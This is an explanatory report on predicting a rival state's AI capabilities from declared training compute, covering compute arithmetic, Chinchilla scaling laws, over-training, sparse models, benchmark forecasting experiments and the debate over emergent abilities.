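# Predicting a Rival State's AI Capabilities from Declared Training Compute

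## What a state can know about a rival's model and what it must infer

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and laws in the European Union, California and New York use training compute to identify models that need closer oversight. It could also help a government judge a rival state's AI. A rival that would never hand over a model for testing might still declare its training compute, as part of an agreement or to reassure other states.

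Researchers disagree about how useful a declaration of training compute would be. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute is the best first filter available to regulators because it is easy to calculate, a developer can estimate it before training starts, and an outside party such as a compute provider can check it. The paper also calls compute "only a crude proxy for model capabilities" and recommends that regulators follow the filter with tests of the model itself, which a rival state cannot do. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, was more skeptical of compute in December 2026. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, he wrote that better algorithms now account for most of the growth in capability, and that a model's error in predicting text reflects what it can do far better than its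 total training compute does.

### What the government has to go on

Suppose a government has a compute figure for one of a rival's models. It may also have tested some of the models the rival has released, since anyone can buy access to commercial models or download published ones. But the model in question may be running only inside the rival's laboratories.

Released models can lag well behind unreleased ones. In the data that Kaplan published, as 机器之心 reports, Anthropic's strongest internal model of November 2026 scored 186.3 on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale of capability that the research group Epoch AI builds by combining scores from many tests. Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, scored 179.4. That gap of 6.9 points is wider than the 4.7 points between Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1. (On Epoch AI's own index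 Fable 5.2 stands at 174, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report, so an analyst should not mix scores from the two versions.)

Without a declaration, a foreign government may know little more about compute than the public does. Companies know their own figures and report them to some regulators, but Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, found no company-reported figure for any model on a timeline of leading models. Half of all the models she looked at lack even an outside estimate, and the estimates that exist can be off by up to a factor of 30. Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, argues that companies should have to publish their figures.

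Some outside estimates of training compute are also unusable for predicting capabilities, however accurate they are. Where developers gave too little information, Epoch AI estimated a language model's compute from its benchmark scores, so using that estimate to predict the same model's scores would be circular.

Hardware gives a looser check. About 72% of the world's AI computing capacity delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. A country's total capacity limits how much compute it could use for training, but an observer cannot tell from that total how the country divided its chips among training runs, experiments and serving users.

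### Compute, training and test scores

Training compute is usually counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single multiplications or additions. Engineers rate a chip by its speed, in FLOP per second. In an example from Heim and Koessler, an Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its rated speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second carries out about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

Most of that work has traditionally gone into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text or other data. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes it as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data. Text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Loss measures the model's error in predicting them, so lower is better. Researchers often express loss as perplexity, which gives the same information in another form.

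Post-training follows pre-training and includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for good answers. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. The pre-training loss does not depend on this stage. Once training is over, the model uses further computation, called inference compute, every time it answers. A developer can let a model work longer on a hard problem and often get a better answer, without adding to the training compute figure.

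A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred mathematics problems with known answers. Benchmark scores are the most common measure of downstream performance, meaning how well a model does at tasks people care about rather than at predicting text.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one, makes training compute harder to count. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it was distilled from and took only 3% as much compute to train. A declaration that covered only the smaller model's own training would be true but would omit most of the computation behind that model's abilities.

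### Calculating compute from size and data

For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, a simple rule gives the compute of pre-training:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about 2 FLOP, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more.

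Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This would occupy about 33,000 A100 chips for a week at their rated speed. Real training runs reach only part of that speed, so the developer would need more chips or more time. The total is a little below 10^25 FLOP, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Meta's Llama 3 70B is about this size, and Epoch AI lists it among the models just under that threshold.

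Many recent models are sparse, using only some of their parameters on each token, and for these the P in the rule has to be the number in use. An analyst also cannot recover both P and D from C alone, because 140 billion parameters and 7.5 trillion tokens also give 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The two models would differ in what they learned and in how much they cost to run.

The rule also omits post-training, which can improve capability out of proportion to the compute it uses. In 2024, Heim and Koessler put the benefit of post-training enhancements at up to the equivalent of 5 to 20 times more training compute. The omission left out little compute then, because fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much as pre-training, and 14% in the largest case they knew of (excluding one small robotics model). Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning.

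### How large training runs are now

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some took much less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The LessWrong user backslashN points out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the figure includes post-training. The strongest models may still have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

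The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. Larger runs may well exist, since most developers keep their figures secret for competitive reasons. The 70-billion-parameter model above used about a sixteenth of 10^26 FLOP, or about an eightieth of Grok 4's total. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

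### From declared compute to real-world ability

To infer what a model can do from a declaration, an analyst has to work through six quantities in turn: declared compute, actual compute, effective compute, loss, benchmark score and real-world ability.

Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the efficiency gain of the developer's recipe over a reference recipe. A recipe is the whole method of training, including architecture, data, optimisation and post-training, and some recipes get more capability out of each FLOP than others. If a new recipe needs 10^25 FLOP to match what an older reference recipe achieved with 10^26, its efficiency gain is ten, so a training run of 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP.

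| Link | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Declared to actual compute | The developer may lie, miscount or leave out work that other developers would include. |
| Actual to effective compute | The rival's recipe may be much more efficient, or much less, than the analyst assumes. |
| Effective compute to loss | The formula that connects them is a fit to past models and may not hold for a larger run or different data. |
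| Loss to benchmark score | Post-training can raise scores a great deal while the pre-training loss stays the same. |
| Benchmark score to real-world ability | The developer may have trained the model towards the tests, so that high scores do not carry over to real work. |

Efficiency is a large source of uncertainty even when the declaration is exact. An Epoch AI newsletter essay gives a best guess that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The essay warns that the data behind such estimates are thin and that the guess might change from one day to the next. On these figures, an analyst who knows only year-old training methods would multiply the declared compute by 10, and could defend any multiplier between 2 and 50. These figures are for the field as a whole, but individual developers also differ at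 any given time, and a state that has kept its methods secret could be more or less efficient than average.

OpenAI's models show that pre-training loss can be a poor guide to benchmark scores. GPT-4o and the later reasoning models o1 and o3 have almost the same loss (0.904, 0.904 and 0.902), yet they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the ECI, according to 机器之心. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. An analyst who ranked the four models by loss would put GPT-4.5 first, even though o1 and o3 are more capable.

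The relation also shifts over time. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. ECI scores have not accelerated as much. OpenAI measured these losses on text from its own codebase, so another developer's loss would be comparable only if it were measured on the same text.

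An analyst can skip some of the links between compute and capability. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares "one-step" methods, which predict a benchmark score directly from compute or release date, with "two-step" methods, which first predict a general measure of performance across many benchmarks and then use it to predict the score. A one-step forecast doesn't require the analyst to estimate the rival's loss or efficiency, but uncertainty about them remains as scatter around the fitted line. The forecast's reliability also depends on how closely the rival resembles the developers whose models were used in the fit.

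### Likely capability, range and upper limit

Whether a prediction method is good enough depends on what the government wants to know. If it wants a single best guess of the model's capability for planning its own research or defences, a method that is right on average will do, even if it is badly wrong about some models.

A state may instead want the range within which the rival model's capability probably lies. It then needs to know how far, and in which direction, the method's past predictions missed for models that weren't used to fit it. A close fit to old data is weak evidence of accuracy here, because the rival's model is new and may have been trained in an unfamiliar way.

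A state may instead want an upper limit on the rival model's capabilities, a level the model almost certainly does not exceed. An agreement that capped training compute to keep dangerous abilities out of reach would depend on such a limit. The average developer's results help little in finding it, because a single developer that got far more out of the same compute would exceed it, as would a model distilled from a much stronger one.

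Any such limit will also become outdated as training methods improve. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier indefinitely without any single training run exceeding 10^26 FLOP. backslashN called the news about Anthropic's compute "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that depend on verifying compute, since clusters too small for anyone to monitor might soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. If a model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and new methods then made training three times as efficient, he reasoned, a copycat would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it.

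## How scaling laws link compute to training loss

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the results of past training runs and use to predict the loss of a new one. Developers use these laws to plan expensive runs, because they can roughly predict the loss of a large run from the results of much smaller ones. To apply the most widely used law to a rival's declared compute, an analyst would also need to know how the developer divided that compute between a larger model and more data, because the division affects the loss.

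### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell smoothly as they increased model size, data or compute. The curves were power laws, so each doubling of a given input cut the loss by the same percentage. Doubling the number of parameters, with plenty of data, cut the loss by about 5%. Ten times more compute, allocated optimally, cut it by about 11%.

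"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) recommended using most additional compute to train a larger model. With ten times as much compute, a developer should make the model 5.5 times as large and use 1.8 times as much data. Large models of the time fit this pattern. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and Gopher had 280 billion, but each was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and found instead that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times larger. To test this, they trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute budget as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests.

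Later research, summarized in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), traced the disagreement to details of the 2020 experiments. Kaplan and colleagues had used small models, excluded the parameters that encode the vocabulary from their count, and given every run the same warm-up period. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that switching from Kaplan's division of compute to Chinchilla's reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.7 at 2023 scales, and that the benefit grows with scale.

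### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann and colleagues summarized their runs in one formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of pre-training, N is the number of parameters (P in the earlier rule for compute) and D is the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants that researchers estimate from past runs.

- E is the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can bring its loss to zero.
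- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size. It shrinks as N grows, and α sets how fast.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from limited training data. It shrinks as D grows, at a rate set by β.

The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication by Epoch AI, recovered 240 of the runs from a graph in the original paper, reading each run's loss from the color of its point. Their new fit gave:

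L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Hoffmann's fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the lead authors confirmed, and rounding in the published paper made the errors worse. The original constants implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although the team had trained Chinchilla at 20. The corrected constants give about 20, which agrees with the two other methods in the original paper. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the original guidance on dividing compute holds up. The individual constants remain uncertain, though. The standard error of B is 1,293, more than half its value.

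### Two models with equal compute

Suppose one developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens, and another trains a model with 7 billion parameters on 140 trillion. Both use 6 × N × D = 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP, so their compute declarations would be identical. The table gives the formula's predictions for both models, along with the parameter and token counts that give the lowest loss for the same compute.

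| Model | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens | 0.081 | 0.032 | 1.93 |
| 7 billion parameters, 140 trillion tokens | 0.182 | 0.014 | 2.01 |
| Best division: about 240 billion parameters, 4.1 trillion tokens | 0.053 | 0.051 | 1.92 |

The smaller model trains on more data, but this lowers its loss by much less than its small size raises it. The gap of 0.08 is significant at this scale, because even ten times more compute, split optimally between model size and data, would lower the predicted loss only from 1.92 to 1.89.

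The gap also shows in the least compute that could have produced each loss. With the best division, a developer could match the 7-billion-parameter model's loss with about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Matching the 70-billion-parameter model's loss would take about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 20 times as much.

These predictions go well beyond the evidence, since none of Hoffmann's runs used more than about 500 billion tokens. The formula also assumes that training uses each piece of text only once, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out, but a developer might have to repeat text to reach 140 trillion tokens. Even if the developer had just 14 trillion distinct tokens and repeating them had no benefit, the formula predicts that the loss would rise only from 2.01 to 2.03.

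### Why developers over-train

Over-training means training a model on more data than would give the lowest loss for the compute used. It is now normal practice. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) gives figures for 257 base models, which have only been pre-trained. The median dense model with 10 to 100 billion parameters was trained on 210 tokens per parameter, about ten times the Chinchilla ratio. The median was 1,040 for dense models with 1 to 10 billion parameters and 6,800 for those below 1 billion.

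Developers train small models on more than 20 tokens per parameter because small models are cheaper to run. The ratio of 20 gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, but it doesn't account for the cost of using the model. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, according to *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026). That is about 1,900 tokens per parameter and 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

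By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with 34 billion parameters could reach the same loss with about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a fifth as much training compute. But it would use more than four times as much compute for each token it processed afterwards, so the smaller model would use less compute in total after processing about 11 trillion tokens for users. These numbers only illustrate the trade-off, because Meta's recipe differs from Hoffmann's. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) shows that a developer has even more reason to over-train if it plans to have its model attempt each problem many times.

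An analyst who assumes that a rival split its compute optimally between model size and training data will tend to predict too low a loss, and so overrate the model.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model, the most common kind of sparse model, contains many sub-networks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. For sparse models, the compute rule uses the number of active parameters rather than the total.

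*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the Chinese company Ant Group with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion are active. By the rule, training it on 1 trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10^21 FLOP. An analyst who used the total parameter count would get a figure about 20 times too high.

Neither of the sparse model's parameter counts, 0.85 billion or 17.5 billion, gives the right loss in the Chinchilla formula. Tian and colleagues also trained a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same data, and the sparse model reached a slightly lower loss with less than a seventh of the compute. For predicting loss, the sparse model was therefore equivalent to a dense model with at least 6.1 billion parameters, and the analyst could not have derived that number from either count.

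Researchers have proposed new formulas for mixture-of-experts models, but they require more information. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), from researchers at Tencent and the University of Macau, presents a formula based on 446 experiments. Its five inputs include the model's total size, its active size and the number of active experts. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports that sparser models could reach a lower loss at every compute budget tested. A rival could therefore lower its loss by making its models sparser, without changing the compute it declares.

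### Why constants do not transfer

Even if the rival also declared its parameter and token counts, the analyst would still need the five constants, which describe one training recipe and one dataset. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that some of their constants depended on how they had split text into tokens and so had no fundamental meaning. The optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters, also matters. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) proposes a common law for several optimizers but has to rescale it for each one.

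In *Skaling*, a paper from Meta, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) used the same method to fit the Chinchilla formula to two large sets of training runs, one of their own and one from another team. The constant E was 1.75 for their own runs and 0.45 for the other team's. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 14 trillion tokens, the first set of constants predicts a loss of about 1.9 and the second about 0.6. Much of that difference may come from how each team measured loss, but an outsider who had only the constants couldn't tell how much.

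Even constants from the same experiments can differ. Hoffmann's original constants, unrounded, predict losses of 1.85 and 1.92 for the two equal-compute models, while the corrected ones predict 1.93 and 2.01. That error is about as large as the gap between the models. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 scaling-law papers, found that differences in training set-up and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that many papers omit details needed to replicate them. An analyst who uses another developer's constants therefore introduces an error of unknown size.

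### How accurate the laws are now

The Chinchilla formula is still standard, but recent work has found faults in it. It treats the effects of model size and data as independent. Videau and colleagues found that this produces errors of several percent when a model has far too little data for its size or far too much, as over-trained models do. On their own runs, the formula fitted almost perfectly within the range of the data but missed the loss of three much larger runs by 5.2% on average. Adding one constant that lets size and data interact cut this error to 0.7%. On another team's runs, the same change barely helped, reducing the error for the largest models from 2.5% to 2.3%. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) argues that the formula has no theoretical basis and that researchers should replace it with a neural network fitted to the same data.

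Predictions can be very accurate when a developer keeps to one recipe. The Marin Community, which publishes open models, trained a series called Delphi in this way and recorded its forecast for the largest run in advance. According to Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a page describing one of the smaller models, the forecast for that run of 10^23 FLOP came within 0.2% of the actual loss. The largest run used about 300 times as much compute as the forecast did. (Forecasting test scores took the team a further step.)

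Even here, accuracy depended heavily on the forecasting method. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several ways of forecasting loss on the seven largest Delphi runs. The Delphi team's own forecast was off by 0.018 on average, while a plain Chinchilla formula fitted to the smaller runs was off by 0.149.

A scaling law can fit small runs closely and still forecast larger ones poorly. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for other constants that fitted each of four published sets of runs at least as well as those from the standard procedure. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data, estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed between these fits by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set.

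Some of that spread arose because the standard procedure had not found the best fit. But on artificial data, two fits within 1% of the best one still disagreed by a factor of 75. A developer can narrow such a range by training a few larger models with the same recipe. A foreign government can do so only if it knows the rival's recipe and has similar data.

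## Controlled experiments that forecast benchmark scores from smaller models

A developer can forecast its next large model's benchmark score by training small models with the same recipe and extrapolating from their results. The developer knows every detail of the recipe and can check the forecast once the large model is trained. A foreign government working from a compute figure could hardly do better, so developers' errors on their own models show roughly the best accuracy it could expect. Most published experiments cover models that have only been pre-trained.

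### GPT-4 and Llama 3

The best-known early forecasts are in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the company predicted the model's final loss from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth as much compute. It measured loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data, and fitted a simple curve:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is training compute, c is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and a and b are constants. The report gives no error figure but describes the forecast as highly accurate.

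OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's pass rate, the chance that one attempt succeeds, on part of HumanEval, a benchmark in which a model writes short Python functions. It extrapolated from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, assuming that the average of −log(pass rate) over a set of problems falls as a power of compute.

OpenAI's forecast used the logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined at zero, so it could include only problems that every small model in the fit solved at least once in many attempts. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the one shown in the published graph. Most of the other forecasts were almost as good, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. A government worried about a rival's new abilities would care most about problems like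 the 15 omitted ones, which small models rarely or never solve.

The report also includes a task called Hindsight Neglect, on which earlier models had become worse as they grew. GPT-4 reversed the trend, so an extrapolation from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline. Outsiders could not reuse any of these curves for GPT-4 because OpenAI kept the model's size and training compute secret.

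Meta described a two-step method for forecasting benchmark scores in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, using up to 10^22 FLOP each, to forecast the scores of a 405-billion-parameter model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 3,800 times as much compute as the largest of the smaller runs.

- In the first step, Meta related compute to the model's loss on the benchmark's correct answers. This "task loss" is low when the model gives the correct answer a high probability.
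- In the second step, it related task loss to accuracy with an S-shaped curve. Weak models score no better than chance and strong ones approach 100%, with a steep rise in between.

Meta added its older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than the small runs, to the second step. They helped determine the upper part of the curve. The forecast slightly underestimated the large model's accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions. Meta showed the result only for that benchmark.

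### The model ladder

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested the two-step method on eight multiple-choice benchmarks and published the error for each. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They trained each size on four amounts of data, from 1 to 10 times the Chinchilla amount (20 tokens per parameter).

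The targets were two open OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. Training the whole ladder took 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 1% of the compute used for the two targets combined. The largest ladder run used about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, so the forecasts extrapolated to models trained with about 80 and 200 times as much compute.

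The team predicted task loss from parameters and tokens with a Chinchilla-type formula, then fitted the S-shaped curve to about 1,400 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). On four benchmarks (MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa), the forecasts for both targets were within 2 percentage points of the actual accuracy. Across all eight benchmarks, the average error was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger, so the errors on the other four must have averaged about 6 points or more.

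The ladder's forecasts were least accurate on ARC Challenge, the benchmark on which Meta's forecast had worked well. They were too low for both targets, by about 17% of the true score. One good forecast is therefore weak evidence that a method will work again, even on the same benchmark.

The team also repeated the first step using compute alone, which is closer to what a declaration would provide. Compute alone fitted the ladder models less well on every benchmark, but it did no worse at predicting the targets' task loss. Averaging the errors the paper lists for each benchmark gives 4.4% for the smaller target and 5.9% for the larger, compared with 5.2% and 6.6% when the team used parameters and tokens. So with the recipe fixed, compute alone predicted task loss about as accurately as parameters and tokens did. But both targets were heavily over-trained, with about 570 and 380 tokens per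 parameter, and a rival's model might not be.

Random variation accounts for some of the error. Bhagia and colleagues found that benchmarks whose task loss varied more over a ladder model's last ten checkpoints tended to have larger forecast errors. They had already dropped BoolQ and Winogrande because the results were too noisy, so the remaining eight benchmarks were probably easier to forecast than a random selection. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) also reports that accuracy on single tasks varies considerably between checkpoints, especially in small models. A developer can reduce this noise by averaging several checkpoints.

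### Forecasting scores directly from compute

When Bhagia and colleagues tried to predict accuracy from parameters and tokens in a single step, their average error exceeded 30 points. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reached the opposite conclusion about one-step forecasts. They argue that two-step methods compound the errors of each step, and that a direct formula extrapolates better:

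−log Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled for multiple-choice tests so that random guessing counts as zero. A and α are constants the researchers fit separately for each benchmark. For example, if Q is 50% and α is 0.3, ten times more compute raises Q to about 71%, and a hundred times more raises it to about 84%.

The Apple team trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks. For the main test, they used 20 training tokens per parameter, fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and forecast the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The error averaged 2.0 points and ranged from 0.5 on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 on GSM8K (school mathematics word problems).

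The two studies conflict less than they seem to. They used different formulas, and the ladder forecasts extended much further beyond the training data. Krajewski and colleagues also excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance from the fit, because such scores were noisy. Their method, like OpenAI's, works only once smaller models have begun to succeed at a task.

Several of these benchmarks are also too easy to reveal much about a strong model. GPT-4 already scored 95.3% on HellaSwag and 96.3% on ARC Challenge in 2023. A government would be more interested in harder tasks, such as programming or mathematics, where a model has to write its own answer.

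Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) studied tests of this kind in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*. They used Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems. They forecast the results of the Pythia model trained with the most compute, about 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP, several times, each time using only models below a chosen level of compute.

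On GSM8K, forecasts from compute were reliable only if the largest model in the fit used at least about a hundredth of the target model's training compute. When each model had 10,000 attempts at every problem, that minimum rose to about a thirtieth. Using parameters and tokens instead of compute did not help much.

Another version of the forecast used the probability that a model assigned to correct worked solutions. Its constants stayed stable even when the models in the fit had used 100,000 times less compute than the target, though its forecasts were no more accurate overall. A rival state could not use this version, because calculating the probabilities requires running the model.

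The limit of about a hundredfold comes from one old and fairly weak family of models, so it may not apply to others. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast spanned a factor of 1,000 in compute, though only for selected problems. A state whose own companies train very large models may be well within a hundredfold of a rival's training compute, but it would still be forecasting from models trained with a different recipe.

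### Why scores are harder to predict than loss

A model's loss depends on the probability it gives to the correct text, but its multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong answers. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) identified this difference as a major reason why scores are harder to predict. They traced the calculation of scores question by question for five model families on 12 benchmarks.

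To score a question, a researcher takes the probability the model gives each listed answer and ignores any other text it might have produced. The model gets the question right if the correct answer has the highest probability on the list. The table shows invented numbers for one question with four possible answers.

| Model | Probability of correct answer | Probabilities of wrong answers | Loss on correct answer | Result |
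|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.04 | 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 | 3.22 | Right |
| Large model A | 0.40 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.92 | Right |
| Large model B | 0.40 | 0.45, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.92 | Wrong |

Both large models have a loss of 0.92 and give the correct answer ten times the probability that the small model does. But model B gives one wrong answer an even higher probability, so it fails a question that the small model gets right. An analyst who predicted the loss exactly still couldn't say whether a large model would get this question right.

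On ARC Challenge, the log probability of the correct answer correlated strongly with compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. That fell to about 40% when the researchers converted the probability to a share of the total given to the listed answers, and fell further when they converted that share to right or wrong. The Brier score, which takes account of how much probability each answer receives, did not restore the relation with compute.

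Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these effects need not cancel out over a whole benchmark, because moving probability from one wrong answer to another can change the result of one question but not another. The ladder study's forecasts were within 2 points on MMLU and HellaSwag, two large benchmarks, so the problem is sometimes manageable.

### How often forecasts from loss fail

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and counted a task as predictable if its scores closely followed a straight line after a simple transformation of loss. Only 18 tasks (39%) qualified. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, varied too much, showed no trend or suddenly jumped. The researchers had the models' actual losses, so these failures arose in predicting scores from loss.

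Small changes in set-up could also alter the pattern. The team compared ten tasks that two studies shared and found clearly different trends on three. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose smoothly in one study but not in the other, which offered fewer answer choices. On BoolQ, one study appeared to show no trend because its models' losses covered too narrow a range.

The text used to measure loss also mattered. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the choice between measuring loss on web text or on computer code changed which of two training datasets looked better.

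The 39% figure comes from one collection of tasks and one kind of curve, so it is not a general success rate. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better methods might make more tasks predictable, and Krajewski and colleagues did much better with a different formula on 12 popular benchmarks. An analyst would therefore need evidence that a particular benchmark scales smoothly before relying on a forecast for it.

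### The debate over emergent abilities

For a government, the most worrying forecasting failure is missing a sudden jump in ability, because scores from smaller models would not predict it. Researchers call abilities that appear this way emergent. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that Jason Wei and others applied the term in 2022 to tasks on which models perform at chance up to a certain scale and then score well above it.

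In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and others replied that many of the jumps resulted from the way researchers scored the tasks. Suppose a task requires ten correct tokens in a row, and a model has the same chance of getting each one right. If that chance is 50%, the model completes the task 0.1% of the time. At 80% it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95%, 60%. The chance per token can therefore rise steadily with scale while the completion rate stays near zero and then climbs steeply.

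A forecaster could get around this problem by predicting the smoother measure first. But Zhengxiao Du and others found that some abilities appear only when pre-training loss falls below a threshold, even when success is measured continuously. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses their work. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, also finds that continuous measures smooth out only some of the jumps.

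Part of the remaining unpredictability is chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the same model that differed only in their random seed, which sets the model's starting values. They used hundreds of seeds in experiments on adding long numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a group that succeeded and a group that mostly failed. The share that succeeded rose gradually with model size, but a researcher who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump.

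The team found a similar split in language models. It took a model with 500 million parameters, reset its last layers in 80 different ways and trained each version further on a mixture that was 10% MMLU material. Some versions scored close to zero because they had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, while others scored 25% (the level of guessing) or higher. The split remained under a continuous measure. A model with 1.5 billion parameters consistently learned the format from the same mixture.

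*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) finds that chance also affects when an ability appears during training. The study used ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Abilities appeared abruptly when a model learned certain attention patterns, which determine the earlier tokens it uses.

All of these experiments used small or partly retrained models, so the size of the effect in frontier models is unknown. If the effect persists there, even someone who knew a rival's training recipe and compute exactly could predict only the probability that its model has a given ability, at least near the scale where that ability first appears.

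### Forecasting the rest of a training run

Once training has started, a developer can also use early results from the large model itself. Hu, Pan and colleagues (*Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, 2026) built a small neural network that forecasts how a model's benchmark scores will change during the rest of its training. The network uses the scores from the first 20% of the run and the probabilities the model assigns to each of 256,000 tokens of test text.

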